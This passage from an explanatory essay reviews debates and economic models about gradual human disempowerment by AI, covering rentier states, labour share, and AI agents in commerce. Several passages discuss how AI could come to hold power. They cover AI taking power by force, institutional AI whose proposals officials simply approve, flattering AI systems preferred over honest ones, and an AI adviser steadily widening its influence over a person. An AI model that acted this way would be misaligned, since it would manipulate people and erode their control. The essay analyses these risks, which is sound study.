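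Something similar happens in *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or other natural resources instead of from taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that AI could turn other states into rentiers. It recommends taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, before governments lose the incentive to do so. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose rulers have used oil money to pay for subsidies and public jobs. But Saudis can't vote out the government that pays them. Norway's citizens do control their country's oil money, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Income that doesn't depend on workers seems to make rulers less accountable mainly where institutions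 were already weak, which is a good reason to settle who owns AI before the money arrives.

### Whether obedient AI would keep people in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would stay in charge if AI systems were aligned. Wages might vanish, but the income would go to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so cheap to copy that competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. People would still have the money, so their demand would still determine what firms make and which films succeed.

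The critic accepts that only a small minority might own much, and therefore predicts that power would pass to a few people, not that everybody would lose it. The critic guesses that total disempowerment despite solved AI alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that shares and benefits depend on a state that enforces property rights and collects taxes, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. The critic answered that people already rely on it completely. Kulveit seems to be right that this reliance would grow, because a worker whose pay stops can hurt the employer at once by not working, while a shareholder whose government cancels her dividends can only appeal to that government.

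Kulveit also doubts that ordinary people could keep their share of an economy changing so fast. One of his supporters added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

Kulveit objects that the critic treats people's preferences as fixed, although culture largely creates them. He says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in the United States, and even what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people who run them. The critic answers that people would own the AI that produced the culture, but this protects the owners more than the audience.

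The disagreement about the state is the most important. The critic can't see why a few dozen political leaders and chief executives, with truthful AI to warn them, would compete until they had lost everything. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how institutions work, because the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. He argues that if a government's AI systems are loyal to the government as an institution, its human officials end up approving whatever the systems propose, and that if the systems are loyal to the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship.

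The systems could instead answer to courts and elected bodies, and the critic suggests giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. But an election removes a government only if somebody makes the loser leave, as soldiers and officials do today. If machines replaced them, enforcing the result would depend largely on whose orders the machines followed.

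Kulveit compares the human rulers of such a state to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he can't spend. A commenter on the notes objected that kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. If AI followed the same pattern, it would have to take power by force somewhere before other governments gave up theirs peacefully, which is closer to the usual story of an AI takeover.

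The critic also thinks people could deal with the problem as it appeared, since it would develop slowly and they could use AI to help. This is reasonable for the early stages. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that economy, culture and state weaken together, people will have less power to respond by the time they understand what is happening. In the critic's own sketch of how this could happen, some twenty AI companies sell systems that flatter their users, users prefer them to honest ones, and anyone who warns about the results seems partisan. The critic found this more convincing than expected, though still not very likely.

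The critic is probably right that rulers and owners could keep control of AI that really obeyed them. But someone who has no wages, no shares and no way to threaten a strike is in much the same position whether a machine or a billionaire makes the decisions. The remedies differ, because a billionaire's AI can be perfectly aligned with him, and better alignment would not spread his power.

### Attempts to model it

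A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence. The paper also had no formal model to show how strong each link would have to be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like it assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. But how far automation can go is an assumption. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces the Forethought paper's one chart to a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which tasks have a maximum difficulty, so machines eventually learn them all. In another of their scenarios, task difficulty has no maximum, and people keep their share of income, at least at first.

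*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows what a single task that machines can never do would change. It uses this production function:

Y = A · C^(1−β) · P^β

Y is output, A is technology, C is cognitive work, P is physical work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If computers do all the cognitive work while some essential physical task still needs people, labour's share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero. With β at 0.2, workers would get 20 percent of income, as in the example above. Their wages would then grow along with output and pass their old level of 60 once total income exceeded 300. So a fall in labour's share can lower wages temporarily or permanently, depending on whether the share stops falling. This result depends on the form of the equation and on the strong assumption that robots never master some essential physical task.

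Other models deal more directly with power, but some assume much of what they are meant to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines people's economic power as their share of all labour income, including what AI "workers" earn. It then assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so human power collapses almost by definition. The measure also ignores capital, so a person who owned every machine in the world would have no economic power. *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) goes further into the causes. In its model, AI can accumulate without limit if the cost of adding more rises less than proportionally, and this accumulation eventually undermines wages and jobs.

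*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. In each round she follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Using the advice raises ε, so an adviser with a little influence can use it to gain more. Someone who starts by asking for directions may end up asking whom to marry. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, and it doesn't show whether institutions behave the same way.

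### Wages, young workers and AI customers

Labour's share of income in American business outside farming fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in 2025, but most of the fall came before 2012, too early for AI to explain it. *Why US Productivity Gains No Longer Reach Workers*, by the investment company PIMCO, attributes the fall to the growth of intangible capital such as software, the increasing dominance of large firms, and the move of services online. PIMCO forecasts that AI will push the share down further, but with the share at 54 percent, employers still need a great many people.

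The evidence about young workers is more specific to AI. Using records from a large American payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The comparison controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, but employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer junior programmers, such as overhiring during the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by no more than a percent or two by the end of 2024.

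Even if AI caused the whole American decline, the decline would show only that employers need fewer beginners in certain jobs. Those people can still move to other work, as workers did after earlier waves of automation. The long-run claim holds only if there is almost no other work to move to.

AI agents have begun to buy and sell, but on people's behalf. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American ChatGPT users buy from some online shops within the chat, confirming each order themselves. Earlier that year, Anthropic had one of its models run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, though later models are far more capable, and its customers were people spending their own money. Programs have placed most of the orders on American stock exchanges for years, and the profits still go to human investors. Critch's production web would need companies that sold mainly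 to other automated companies and whose profits no longer reached any person.

Such a change might begin well before AI could replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win business while their human members mostly relay the AI's suggestions, employment figures could still look healthy after people had stopped making the decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, therefore recommend tracking how many members of the groups that make important decisions are human. They also want organizations to check whether they still have the staff and knowledge to resume making those decisions themselves.
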